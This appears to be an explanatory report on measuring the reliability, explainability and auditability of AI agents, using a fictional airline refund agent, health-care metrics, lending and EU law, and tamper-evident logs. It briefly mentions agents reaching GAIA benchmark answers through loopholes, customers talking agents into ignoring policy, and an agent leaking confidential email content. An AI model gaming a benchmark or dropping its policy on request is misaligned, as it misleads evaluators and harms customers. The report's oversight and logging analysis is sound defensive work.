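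Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task and so varies more in which one it uses. They turned off randomness in the models' word choice wherever the provider allowed it, so models may be less consistent in ordinary use than in these tests.

In the airline setting, the AI judge checked for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, skipped identity checks and cases where customers persuaded the agent to ignore the policy. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models, which is a concern for an agent whose main job is to pay refunds.

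The public dashboard for this work, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, still covers the same 15 models. The newest are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so it doesn't cover models released since May 2026. The Princeton team also closed several loopholes that let agents reach GAIA's answers, including copies of the answer file on public websites.

Three Princeton entries on the dashboard show how the airline results changed over time: *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

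| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Prompt robustness | 1.000 | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Brier score | 0.380 | 0.695 | 0.844 |
| Compliance | 0.359 | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| Harm severity | 0.300 | 0.375 | 0.400 |
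| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Claude 3 Haiku is the only small model of the three, so the table mixes progress over time with differences in size. Haiku's high outcome consistency mostly reflects tasks that it failed every time. Its perfect prompt robustness means only that rephrasing the prompts did not lower its accuracy, which was already only 20.5%.

The differences in consistency also rest on very few tasks. Every accuracy and compliance figure in the table is a multiple of 1/78, which is consistent with three runs of 26 tasks rather than the five runs in the protocol. If so, Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on seven tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and GPT-5.5 on five. The slight fall in compliance between the two GPT models comes from a single run of one task. The gains in calibration and compliance since 2024 are too large to be due to chance, but 26 tasks from a fictional airline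 cannot show much about small differences between recent models.

### How health care adapts the measures

A hospital that wants an agent to renew prescriptions or book appointments would learn little from an airline benchmark. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health-care organisations and technology companies, has collected metrics for such agents. Its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* sorts them into four groups: usefulness, fairness, safety and reliability, and business. For each metric, it lists the purpose, the stage at which to use it, whether the developer or the hospital should use it, and any published results.

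Some of the metrics add stricter conditions to general ones. CHAI's goal completion rate resembles the τ-bench score, but a run counts as a success only if the agent also avoided unsafe, unauthorised or policy-violating actions. An agent that renewed the right prescription without a required check would pass a test that examined only the final record, but it would fail this one. CHAI's "autonomy index" is the share of a workflow's steps that the agent completes correctly without human help. Experts define the steps in advance and may accept several routes to the same goal.

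Other metrics need clinical material. MedAgentBench has 300 clinician-written tasks in a simulated patient-record system. The best result CHAI lists for it is 69.67%, by the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newer PhysicianBench has 100 longer tasks with 670 checkpoints, so a tester can see how far an agent got before it failed. The best model completed 46% of the tasks on a single attempt.

For some jobs, it is useful to compare an agent with what staff do now. In a study of emergency triage, AI-assisted decisions gave the right priority in 89.3% of 150 cases, compared with 74.7% of 150 cases under the usual procedure. In another study, doctors changed 31.5% of the text in AI-drafted summaries of hospital stays and 44.8% of the text in summaries drafted by other physicians. A hospital can act on figures like these more easily than on a benchmark score, because they show what it would gain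 or lose by switching.

CHAI warns that published results are reference points, not pass marks, because performance varies with the setting, specialty and patients. It tells organisations to set thresholds against their own baseline and to revisit them as use changes. This is sensible, but it leaves each hospital to decide what level of safety is acceptable. The evidence behind the metrics is also uneven. For the share of callers who hang up on a voice agent before it has finished, CHAI cites a study of the use of online health services between 1999 and 2002, and notes that the study does not measure abandoned calls. Other entries deal with ordinary prediction software rather than agents.

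CHAI also quotes a review of how researchers evaluate agents, in which 83% of studies reported technical metrics, 53% assessed safety and 30% assessed how the agent worked for its users. Judging agents by measured behaviour requires choosing which behaviour to measure, and researchers have so far mostly chosen what is easiest to score.

### The choice of weights

Rabanser and colleagues compute overall reliability as the plain average of three parts:

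R = (R_Con + R_Pred + R_Rob) / 3

R_Con averages the outcome, step and resource metrics, R_Pred is the Brier score, and R_Rob averages the three robustness ratios. For GPT-5.5 in the airline domain, these are 0.839, 0.844 and 0.973, which average 0.89. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average because an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic 1% of the time would otherwise look fine. They want deployers to treat safety as a separate condition that an agent must meet.

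Critics can fairly call these choices arbitrary, and they affect the results. In the GAIA results on Princeton's *Benchmark* page, three agents share an overall reliability of 0.82 although their accuracies are 25.7%, 54.7% and 76.2%. On the airline tasks, Claude 3 Haiku scores 0.70 even though it broke a rule in nearly two-thirds of its runs. Nearly all agents have high robustness, so including it in the average narrows the gaps between their scores. If the overall score were the lowest of the three parts instead, Claude 3 Haiku would get 0.38, GPT-5.2 0.70 and GPT-5.5 0.84, and progress would look much faster.

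Rabanser and colleagues concede that the choices are subjective and advise deployers to pick their own weights or look at the individual metrics. This advice works well for an airline, which can decide that compliance and correct amounts matter most and ignore the average. It is a weaker defence of the headline finding that reliability has barely improved, because that finding depends on the average. The evidence for slow progress is stronger in the individual metrics, especially in outcome consistency and in discrimination on GAIA. But outcome consistency is hard to compare with accuracy, because a model that fails every task gets a perfect consistency score. On GAIA, the least accurate agent, at 12.9%, ties for the highest outcome consistency.

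### Whether better models will be reliable anyway

A second objection is that none of this will matter for long, because a model that is always right is also always consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true of a perfect model but consider it irrelevant in practice, because current models are far from perfect and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

The objection is stronger for outcome consistency than they allow. An agent with accuracy *a* has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². At GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5%, this minimum is only 0.35, which leaves plenty of room for erratic behaviour. The minimum rises to 0.81 at 95% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. A specialised agent's tasks also do not keep getting harder, as benchmarks do. Refund requests, for example, will stay about as difficult as they are now, so a model that becomes nearly perfect at them must also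 become consistent.

The same argument does not work for the other metrics. An agent could handle every request correctly in its original wording and still fail when the request is rephrased. It could leave the database in the correct state every time and still skip the identity check. If it handled 99% of 100,000 refunds correctly, it would get 1,000 wrong. The airline's staff could find those in time only if the agent's confidence was lower on them than on the rest.

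## The view that agents should give reasons people can check

Suppose the airline's agent handles 100,000 refund requests and gets 99.5% of them right. It refuses 2,000 passengers, and all 500 of its mistakes are among those refusals. One in four refusals is therefore wrong, despite the agent's high overall accuracy.

On this view, people can contest a decision only if they know its grounds, so the deployer owes them grounds that they can check. Suppose an airline's agent refuses a customer a refund. If it tells her only that her request does not qualify, she can ask again or give up. If it tells her that she booked 26 hours ago and that her fare allows refunds only within 24 hours, she can open her confirmation email, see that she booked 13 hours ago and say so. She can do this without knowing how a language model works. She may also have evidence that the airline lacks, and she has more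 reason than anyone to look for the mistake. If an insurer's agent refuses to pay for surgery because the patient has not tried physiotherapy, her doctor can send the record of twelve sessions.

### What the law requires

US lenders have had such a duty since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant why, either at once or on request. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) explained in *Circular 2023-03* (2023) that the reasons must be specific, cover the main grounds and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". That last condition is demanding for AI agents. A lender could not simply copy an agent's own account of a refusal into the letter, because the account might be plausible without giving the actual reason.

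The CFPB had already told lenders in a 2022 circular that they must give specific reasons even if a complex algorithm makes the reasons hard to identify. The 2023 circular added that broad categories are not enough. Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications* (2023) gives the example of a lender that lowers a customer's credit limit because of where she shops. "Purchasing history" would be too vague, and the lender would have to disclose details such as the type of shop or goods.

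In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with 65 other guidance documents. In the notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), it called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and said it was cutting back enforcement. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) points out that the CFPB did not dispute the content of any of the documents in the notice. According to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*, the CFPB has since also rolled back its fair lending rule. But the duty to give specific reasons is in the Act itself, which only Congress can change, and applicants can sue under it. Lenders no longer have the CFPB's guidance on how the duty applies to AI, and the CFPB is less likely to enforce it.

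If a consumer report contributed to the refusal, the lender must also name the company that supplied it, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The applicant's rights over information such as a rental history depend on how the lender obtained it. A lender whose agent gathers its own information therefore has to know where each item came from.

Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to automated tools that materially influence decisions about lending, insurance, health care, jobs, education, housing and essential public services. After an adverse decision, the deployer has 30 days to send the consumer a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it. The consumer can then ask for the tool's name and version and the sources of the personal data, correct errors in that data, and request a review by a trained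 person who can overrule the decision.

But the act has gaps. Unlike the federal credit law, it does not expressly require the deployer to give the main reasons for a decision. The deployer has to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and it may withhold trade secrets if it tells the consumer it is doing so. The state has now adopted detailed rules. *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that they also set out when a company can decline a request for review. The act does not cover airline refunds.

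Article 86 of the EU's AI Act requires deployers to give people who ask "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right covers most of the Act's listed high-risk uses. The EU has postponed the main duties for those uses to December 2027. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, so the refund is again not covered.

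The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, may reach further because it covers any decision with legal or similarly significant effects that a company makes by automated means alone, rather than a list of specific uses. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian woman who had failed an automated credit check for a €10-a-month phone contract. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

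### Four things people call an explanation

These laws don't specify what form an explanation should take, and people use "explanation" to mean several different things. In the earlier example, the agent based its refusal on the rule for the wrong fare. The passenger might have bought a refundable "Flex" ticket 13 hours earlier, but the agent's search returned the conditions for the cheaper "Saver" fare, which allows no refunds.

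A decision rule can serve as its own explanation if it is simple enough to read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. US courts were using COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that may draw on more than 130 factors, to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Rudin showed that a model with three if-then rules, based on age, sex and number of past offences, was about as accurate on data from Florida. She argued that a separate explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the model, nobody would need the model. A readable refund rule might be "pay in full if the fare is Flex and the booking is at most 24 hours old". The passenger could apply it to her own ticket and see that the airline owes her $240.

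A feature-importance score estimates how much each input contributed to the result. Two common methods, SHAP and LIME, do this by varying the inputs and observing how the output changes. For agents, Raza and colleagues describe a version that removes or replaces one tool result and runs the task again:

Δₜ = d(O(T), O(T∖t))

Here T is the full set of tool results, T∖t is the same set without result *t*, O is the outcome, and *d* measures the difference between the outcomes. If the agent refuses in ten of ten runs with the Saver conditions and in two of ten without them, the difference in the refusal rate is 0.8. An engineer would then know which document to look at, but the passenger would learn only that a document mattered a great deal, not that it was the wrong one. Raza and colleagues also warn that SHAP and LIME scores can change a lot after a small change in the input.

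Citations show which documents an answer refers to. If the refusal cited "Saver fare conditions, section 3", the passenger would probably spot the mistake at once. Raza and colleagues suggest a simple check that the cited documents are ones the agent really retrieved:

A_f = |D_cite ∩ D_ret| / max{1, |D_cite|}

D_cite is the set of documents the answer cites, and D_ret is the set the agent retrieved. If the agent cites four documents and the trace shows that it retrieved three of them, the score is 0.75, and the fourth may be invented. The check does not cover what the documents say. The mistaken refusal scores a perfect 1 because the agent did retrieve the Saver conditions.

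Stated reasoning is the model's own account of its decision, such as "this ticket is non-refundable, so I must decline". It is the easiest kind to read and takes almost no effort to produce. In this case it would help the passenger only if it mentioned the fare. It may also differ from what led to the refusal, so Raza and colleagues advise treating it as a hypothesis to check against the trace.

The readable rule or the citation would help the passenger most with this mistake, since she can compare either with her ticket. Other mistakes need different evidence. If the agent had found the Flex conditions but counted the 24 hours back from departure, a citation would look fine, while stated reasoning that included the calculation might expose the error.

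### The Minimal Explanation Packet

Raza and colleagues propose combining several of these in one file for each decision, which they call the Minimal Explanation Packet. It has six parts:

| Part | What it contains | In the mistaken refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Plan summary | The main decision points and the options the agent rejected | Refuse the refund; rejected option: pass the case to staff |
| Evidence references | An identifier and a hash for each source | Saver fare conditions, current version |
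| Tool traces | The inputs, outputs and errors of each call | Booking lookup: Flex fare, booked Monday at 20:00 |
| Policy and fairness deltas | The safeguards that the run triggered, and any differences in treatment between groups | "No refunds on Saver fares"; a gap of 0.02 in refusal rates between men and women |
| Signatures and timestamps | Digital signatures and the times of the run | Signed by the agent and the airline, Tuesday at 09:14 |
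| Resource use | Estimated energy, carbon emissions and computing steps | Six steps |

A hash is a short code that software computes from a file, and any change to the file gives a different code. An investigator can use the hash to confirm that the fare conditions on file are the ones the agent read. Anyone who compares the second and third rows of the table would find the mistake, because the booking is for a Flex fare but the conditions are for a Saver fare.

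Software also checks the packet before releasing a decision. It confirms that the packet carries its signatures, that the hashes match the trace, that the agent's actions agree with its plan to at least a threshold τ, and that the gap between groups is no larger than a limit ε. If any check fails, the software flags the decision, alerts a person and reverses what the agent has done. The deployer has to choose both thresholds and calculate the gap between groups from many earlier decisions, because a refusal rate can't be calculated from a single refund.

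The mistaken refusal could pass all four checks, because the agent refused as planned and every signature and hash is valid. The gate tests whether the packet is complete and consistent, so somebody still has to read it to see whether the decision was right.

Few passengers would want to read such a file, so Raza and colleagues would give customers a plain-language summary and a way to appeal, and give auditors the signed original. Their example is a shop's customer-service agent that can issue refunds, where they identify several likely gaps. Customers do not learn why the agent did or did not pass their case to a supervisor. They also cannot see whether their past purchases or complaints affected the result, and the agent rarely indicates how uncertain it is about what it has retrieved. Raza and colleagues have not yet tried the packet on a working agent or tested whether customers would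 understand the summaries.

### Scoring an answer against its sources

The citation check above cannot tell whether a document supports what the agent said. Grounding metrics try to measure this. Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-FACETS*, present an open-source tool that calculates them in a web browser, so that a pharmacologist or a compliance officer can use it without programming. The user enters a question, the retrieved text and the answer. A language model splits the answer into single claims and compares each with the retrieved text. The score is

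grounding = supported claims / all claims

Suppose the agent's search returns the passenger's booking record and the Flex conditions, and the agent makes five claims:

1. Your ticket is a Flex fare. (Supported by the booking record.)
2. You can get a full refund within 24 hours of booking. (Supported by the conditions.)
3. After that, we keep a $50 fee. (Unsupported: neither document mentions a fee.)
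4. The money goes back to your original card. (Supported by the conditions.)
5. It will arrive within three days. (Unsupported: neither document gives a time.)

Three of the five claims have support, so grounding is 0.6. Such a score is easy to misread. In their own example, Lucas and colleagues describe 0.6 as three unsupported claims out of five, but by their definition it means three supported claims. The tool also displays a list of the unsupported claims, which is more useful than the score because it shows the airline exactly which sentences to check.

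Lucas and colleagues call this score "faithfulness", but it measures only whether the answer agrees with the documents, not whether the stated reasons caused the decision. It also gives every claim the same weight, so an invented delivery time counts as much as an invented fee. The tool's dashboard marks scores below 0.7 as higher risk, so an answer with ten claims could include three invented ones without triggering the warning. The refusal based on the Saver conditions would score 1, because every claim in it matches the retrieved text.

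A second score, context relevance, is the share of retrieved sentences that bear on the question. It might catch the wrong fare conditions, but only if the question includes the passenger's fare type. A third score measures whether the answer addresses the question at all. To compute it, a language model writes questions that the answer would fit, and the tool measures how similar they are to the original question.

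The tool also displays the model's uncertainty. For each token, a word or part of a word, some providers report the probability that the model gave it. The tool colours tokens from dark green, for a probability of at least 0.8, to red, for one below 0.2. It can be misleading to average these over a whole answer. If nine tokens have a probability of 0.95 and the tenth, the "24" in "24 hours", has 0.2, the average of their logarithms is

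(9 × ln 0.95 + ln 0.2) / 10 ≈ −0.21

which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.81. The sentence as a whole would count as dark green although the model was close to guessing the one number that matters.

Colouring individual tokens avoids this problem but has others. A low probability may mean only that the model could have chosen another word, such as "reimbursement" for "refund", and a model can give a wrong word a high probability. Lucas and colleagues add that probabilities from different models are not comparable, and that their tool can get them from only a few providers. They have not yet studied whether compliance officers or other experts can use the tool to find errors. Scriptor Artis, a company with its own AI platform, funded the work.

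### Readable rules around the model

The obvious objection to Rudin's approach is that simple models cannot do an agent's work. Three if-then rules can sort defendants using a table of facts, but they cannot hold a conversation, search through fare conditions or interpret a message such as "my mother is in hospital and I can't fly on Friday". Any system that can do these things today contains a language model, and nobody can read a language model's workings the way they can read three rules.

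People who hold this view can reply that the language model does not have to make the decision. It can talk to the passenger and find her booking, and ordinary software can then apply a readable rule:

pay if identity is verified, and the fare is Flex, and hours since booking ≤ 24, and the passenger has agreed to the amount

If the rule blocks the payment, the software can report which condition failed, for example "hours since booking: 26, limit: 24". That is the actual reason for the refusal, because the refusal depended on nothing else. Hong and colleagues found that simple software checks could enforce most of the security and safety rules in the benchmarks they studied. The agent can pass cases outside the rules, such as the mother in hospital, to an employee who decides and writes down why.

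This is a good answer for refunds, as long as the airline closes two loopholes. The fare and booking time must come straight from the database, because the rule would apply any wrong value the model entered. The agent must also be unable to refuse a refund on its own. If it tells the passenger that her ticket is non-refundable without calling the payment software, the rule does not run and there is no failed condition to report.

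The reply is weaker where the decision consists of reading and judgement. The insurance system that Pan and colleagues describe follows a fixed, fully readable sequence of steps, but one step is to review whether a treatment is medically necessary, and no short rule can settle that. The most checkable reason the insurer could give is the exact criterion the patient failed to meet, with the passages of her records that the agent relied on, so that her doctor can see what the agent missed or misread.

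## The view that agents must leave a trustworthy record

Suppose a passenger discovers in March that an airline's AI agent refunded her January ticket, but she never received the money. The airline has to find out who asked for the refund, how the agent verified that person's identity and which card received the $240. Test results can't answer these questions, and the reasons the agent gave in January don't help her if it gave them to a thief. Nobody can repeat the run, so the answers must come from a record that the agent's software made at the time.

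Without such a record, the airline could still pay her, but it could not tell whether the agent had broken the policy, whether a supplier should bear the loss, or how many other passengers the thief had impersonated. Nian and colleagues argue that accountability requires auditability, citing a similar case in which an agent disclosed confidential information in an email. They expect this to remain true as models improve, because many failures start outside the model, for example when a supplier updates a tool.

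### What an auditor has to establish

Nian and colleagues write the result of an audit as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here *s* is the action under audit, *c* is its context, ν is "comply" or "violate", *r* is the responsible component or chain of components, and σ is what protects the record from changes. In the January case, *s* might be the payment of $240 to a card ending in 7731, and *c* might include a failed attempt with another card. ν would be "violate" if the agent had accepted a booking reference as proof of identity. *r* would run from the payment tool through the agent to the person who made the request, and σ might be a digital signature on the log.

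Each part of the verdict depends on a different property of the log. Nian and colleagues call these properties action recoverability, lifecycle coverage, policy checkability, responsibility attribution and evidence integrity. They argue that an auditor needs all five, since a log can have any four and lack the fifth. They have no formal proof that these five are enough.

### Ten actions and one missing field

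Suppose the agent handles a refund correctly in ten actions:

1. Look up the booking.
2. Send a one-time code to the passenger's phone.
3. Check the code she enters.
4. Retrieve the fare rule.
5. Ask her to agree to a refund of $240.
6. Call the payment tool, which times out.
7. Ask the card processor whether the payment went through.
8. Call the payment tool again, this time successfully.
9. Release the seat.
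10. Send a confirmation.

An auditor needs five fields for each action: its type, time, inputs, result and any error. A complete log of the airline's ten actions would therefore hold 50 fields. The actual log holds 49 because a privacy filter deleted the passenger's reply in step 5. The log also does not link steps 7 and 8 to the failed payment, and for steps 6 to 8 it shows the payment tool but not which agent called it or for whom.

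| Property | Metric | Calculation | The airline's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Action coverage rate | Recorded actions / relevant actions | 10/10 = 1 |
| Action recoverability | Record fidelity | Average share of needed fields per recorded action | (9 × 1 + 4/5)/10 = 0.98 |
| Lifecycle coverage | Phase coverage | Visible phases / phases that occurred | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 |
| Lifecycle coverage | Gap burden | Steps (or time) in the missing phases | 2 steps |
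| Policy checkability | Policy decidability rate | Decidable rules / all rules | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |
| Responsibility attribution | Attribution completeness | Actions with a full chain / relevant actions | 7/10 = 0.7 |
| Responsibility attribution | Chain depth | Average number of links recovered | (7 × 3 + 3 × 1)/10 = 2.4 |
| Evidence integrity | Integrity strength | Level 0 to 3 | Depends on the log's protection |

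The six phases here are identification, fare check, agreement, payment, retry and closing. The retry counts as missing because an auditor cannot be certain whether step 8 repeated the failed payment or issued a second refund.

The log covers every action and keeps 98% of the fields. It includes the agent's question to the passenger and the payment, but not her answer, so nobody can use it to decide whether the agent followed the rule to get her agreement before paying.

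An average such as record fidelity hides this kind of gap. Nian and colleagues therefore require a log to pass a separate threshold on every metric in the table except chain depth. A strict threshold for decidability would expose the missing reply, but they give no guidance on where to set the thresholds. The decidability rate also weights every rule equally, so a log that leaves the identity rule undecidable scores the same as one that leaves a rule about greetings undecidable.

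Two of the metrics need information that is not in the log. If the log has no approval phase, an auditor cannot tell whether nobody approved the refund or nobody recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues leave this problem open. Action coverage has a similar weakness, because its denominator is the number of actions that took place, including any missing from the log.

### How a log shows tampering

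Nian and colleagues grade evidence integrity on four levels:

- **Level 0:** anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a sign.
- **Level 1:** the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography ties them together.
- **Level 2:** hashes link each entry to the one before it.
- **Level 3:** a digital signature lets outsiders verify entries without relying on the original system.

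Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the formula for a typical hash chain:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

SHA-256 is a common hash function, eᵢ is the *i*-th event in a standard text format, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The software joins a fixed value h₀ to the first event and hashes the result to get h₁. It then does the same with h₁ and the second event to get h₂, and so on.

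If an employee later changes the card number in event 8, anyone who recomputes h₈ will get a different value from the one in the log. To hide the change, the employee has to replace h₈ and every hash after it, which takes a computer very little time. The chain alone therefore stops only a forger who cannot rewrite the rest of the log.

Signatures make this much harder. At intervals, the logging software signs the latest hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The employee can recompute the hashes but can't sign the new ones without the private key. The airline can sign them if it holds the key, so a passenger who distrusts the airline needs someone else to have kept an earlier hash. The airline could send the latest hash to an outside body every hour without revealing any passenger data.

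A signature also protects a log only against changes made after signing. If the airline signs its January log in March, the signature can't show whether anyone changed the log in February.

### Three tests of whether this is needed and practical

Nian and colleagues support their argument with a scan of agents' code, a test of a control that runs alongside an agent, and an attempt to determine responsibility without a log. Members of the group built the tools for all three.

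Nian and colleagues scanned six well-known open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, with a program presented in *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026). Without running the agent, the program checks Python code and configuration files for exposed passwords, excessive privileges and paths by which unchecked text can reach a sensitive function. It reported 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept whatever input the model gives them. Nian and colleagues reason that projects with such basic security gaps are unlikely to meet the stricter demands of an audit.

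The result could be too high because it counts automated warnings, although the group calls it a lower bound. Only 134 of the 617 findings were in the highest confidence tier. When the group scanned another project, OpenClaw, with a later version of the program, automatic triage dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms. Two of the six projects, Generative Agents and MLAgentBench, are research software that never serves customers. The scan also did not measure logging directly, so it is weak evidence about how auditable commercial agents are.

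The second study is more useful to a deployer. Aegis is a firewall that intercepts each tool call before it runs, searches the inputs for signs of danger and applies the deployer's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human, and writes a signed, hash-chained log entry in every case. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so a passenger would not notice the added delay.

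Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a set the researchers assembled, and wrongly blocked 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. That error rate could matter more than the delay. If it applied independently to each of the ten actions in the refund, about 11% of correct refunds would trigger at least one false alarm. The entries show which component made a call, but not the full chain of agents behind it.

The third study deals with text that has lost its log, such as a report that combines the work of several agents and that someone has pasted into an email. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, give each agent a secret key that makes some tokens slightly more likely and others less likely, in a pattern that varies with the preceding words. An auditor with all the keys slides a window of *w* tokens along the text and scores each agent *a*:

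f(t, a) = (1/w) Σⱼ xⱼ(a)

where the sum runs over the tokens in the window that starts at position *t*, and xⱼ(a) measures how well token *j* fits that agent's pattern. A shift in the scores marks the point where one agent stopped writing and another began.

For teams of four to six agents, the method attributed 82–87% of tokens to the right agent. Language models given only the text attributed at most 32% correctly. Two older watermarking schemes, which also hide a signal in the choice of words, reached 74–84%, so most of the benefit comes from having any such signal.

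Nian, Cao and colleagues then removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed runs and tried to identify the agent responsible. Three existing methods succeeded in at most 4% of cases. With the hidden signals, the success rate was 22–24%, which is still wrong about three times in four. Every agent has to cooperate from the start, and heavy rewriting weakens the signal. The signal shows only which agent wrote a passage, so it would not help the airline find out where the $240 went.

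### Recording changes as well as runs

An agent can mishandle a refund because an employee added a line about vouchers to its instructions weeks earlier. The log of the refund might show those instructions but not who approved the change. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log covering the whole life of a system so that investigators can find such information. In one of its examples, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and investigators have to search several software tools and email threads to learn which version of the chatbot was live.

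In this design, small programs inside the training and deployment tools automatically report events, such as when someone starts a training run or changes the prompt template. Employees add entries for approvals, waivers of normal controls, and formal statements, for example that the firm has a licence for the data. Each of these entries shows who made the decision, why, and what it covers. Both kinds of entry go into one hash chain, which an auditor can filter by model or deployment.

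The design also accommodates suppliers who refuse to share their logs. A model provider can publish a signed pointer to a log entry, with a hash and a few non-sensitive facts such as the model's version number. The airline's auditor could then confirm that the provider had logged a safety evaluation of that version before the airline started using it, without seeing the evaluation.

Ojewale and colleagues have built a small open-source library along these lines but have not yet studied how auditors would use it. They acknowledge that the trail shows the order of events but not their causes. If refusals doubled the day after the voucher line appeared, an investigator would still have to test whether the line caused the increase.

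### A ledger inside the decision process

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes Agentic Redux, a system in which logging is part of how the agents reach decisions, whereas most logging tools monitor an agent from outside. Sterling designed the system for billing under AHCCCS, Arizona's Medicaid programme, which has complicated rules on when it pays for urine drug tests.

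In Sterling's example, a patient named David has gone more than 90 days without a positive test, so the programme covers up to three detailed tests in 90 days. His detailed test on 23 March is negative. On 26 March a cheaper screening test detects opioids, and his provider orders a second detailed test to confirm the result. But the screening result moves David into a group limited to one detailed test every seven days, so the programme will not pay for the second test, although a billing agent using information from before the screening would approve the claim.

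Agentic Redux has separate agents for lab orders, billing and clinical status. Each agent can read only part of the data and can only propose changes. A central program can read all the data and checks each proposal against a list of rules. It records each decision in exactly one entry, which shows that the change passed, or why the program refused it or sent it to a person. Sterling proves, for a mathematical model of the software, that no approved change breaks a rule and that the program never alters or skips an entry.

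This goes further than an ordinary log because the reason recorded in the ledger is the test that decided the case. The proof doesn't rule out bugs in real software, so Sterling recommends adding a separate monitor. It also doesn't prevent someone from mistranslating the seven-day rule, in which case the program will enforce the wrong rule and accurately record that it did.

For an agent that researches case law, the important question is often whether a source supports a claim. *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI* describes automated checks for this that NIST, the US standards agency, is building. The test system writes a report from a set of trusted documents. A language model then checks whether each cited source supports the claim, whether the report leaves out an important part of the source, and whether the source is strong enough for the conclusion. The system stores each verdict,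 with reasons, in a machine-readable audit trail.

A lawyer could use such a trail to find doubtful citations quickly. But its verdicts are a model's judgments, not recorded facts such as the time the agent opened a document. NIST describes the work as early research and is still asking for suggestions about where to apply it.

### What the law and the common protocol require

Shaw explains that Article 12(1) of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers will have to keep the logs for at least six months.

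Article 12 does not mention hashes or signatures, so a provider could arguably comply with a log that its own staff can edit. The technical standards that will fill in the details may require more. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for some disputes. If a bank's agent refuses a loan in January and the applicant sues the following year, the bank may have lawfully deleted the log.

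The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the usual standard for connecting agents to tools, imposes no comparable duty. It defines how an agent requests a refund from a payment tool, but not what either side should record about the request. Developers download its main software kits almost half a billion times a month, according to the July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so a common log format would reach very many agents. In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, Duraphe (2026) welcomes the protocol's better access controls but criticises its lack of built-in standards for tracing and logging.

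The protocol's maintainers know about the gap. Model Context Protocol's *2026 MCP roadmap*, published in March, listed audit trails among the problems that companies kept running into. The maintainers had no working group on such problems at the time and expected to solve most of them with optional extensions. By August, most of the effort had gone into authorisation. Model Context Protocol's *MCP roadmap* (2026) sets out five new priorities. Audit trails are not among them, but a standard way to identify agents and the users they act for is, and it would help with attribution.

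The July release also deprecated Logging, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes as a way for a tool's server to send log messages to the agent's software. The feature will keep working for at least a year, and the foundation recommends general tools such as OpenTelemetry instead. The same release also removed sessions from the protocol, which may affect investigators more. They can no longer use a session number to group the calls that belong to one refund, so the airline has to attach its own reference number to each call.

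### Privacy and cost

To let an auditor answer every question about a refund, a log would have to contain the passenger's name, her travel plans and perhaps her explanation that her mother is in hospital. But data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues suggest redaction, encryption and selective recording, but concede that they have not shown which of these methods preserve enough detail for an audit.

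In step 5, the redaction filter deleted everything the passenger typed, including the one word the auditor needed. The airline could avoid this by deciding in advance which facts its rules depend on and storing only those, for example "passenger agreed to $240 at 09:12". This works for rules that a machine can check, but someone has to read the conversation to investigate a complaint that the agent was misleading or rude.

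Ojewale and colleagues recommend putting hashes and short summaries in the main log and keeping the full text in a separate store with stricter access. The airline could then delete the text when the law required it, and the chain would still verify. But a plain hash of a short reply hides very little, because anyone can compute the hash of "yes" and compare the two. The software therefore has to mix a secret random value into the text before hashing it.

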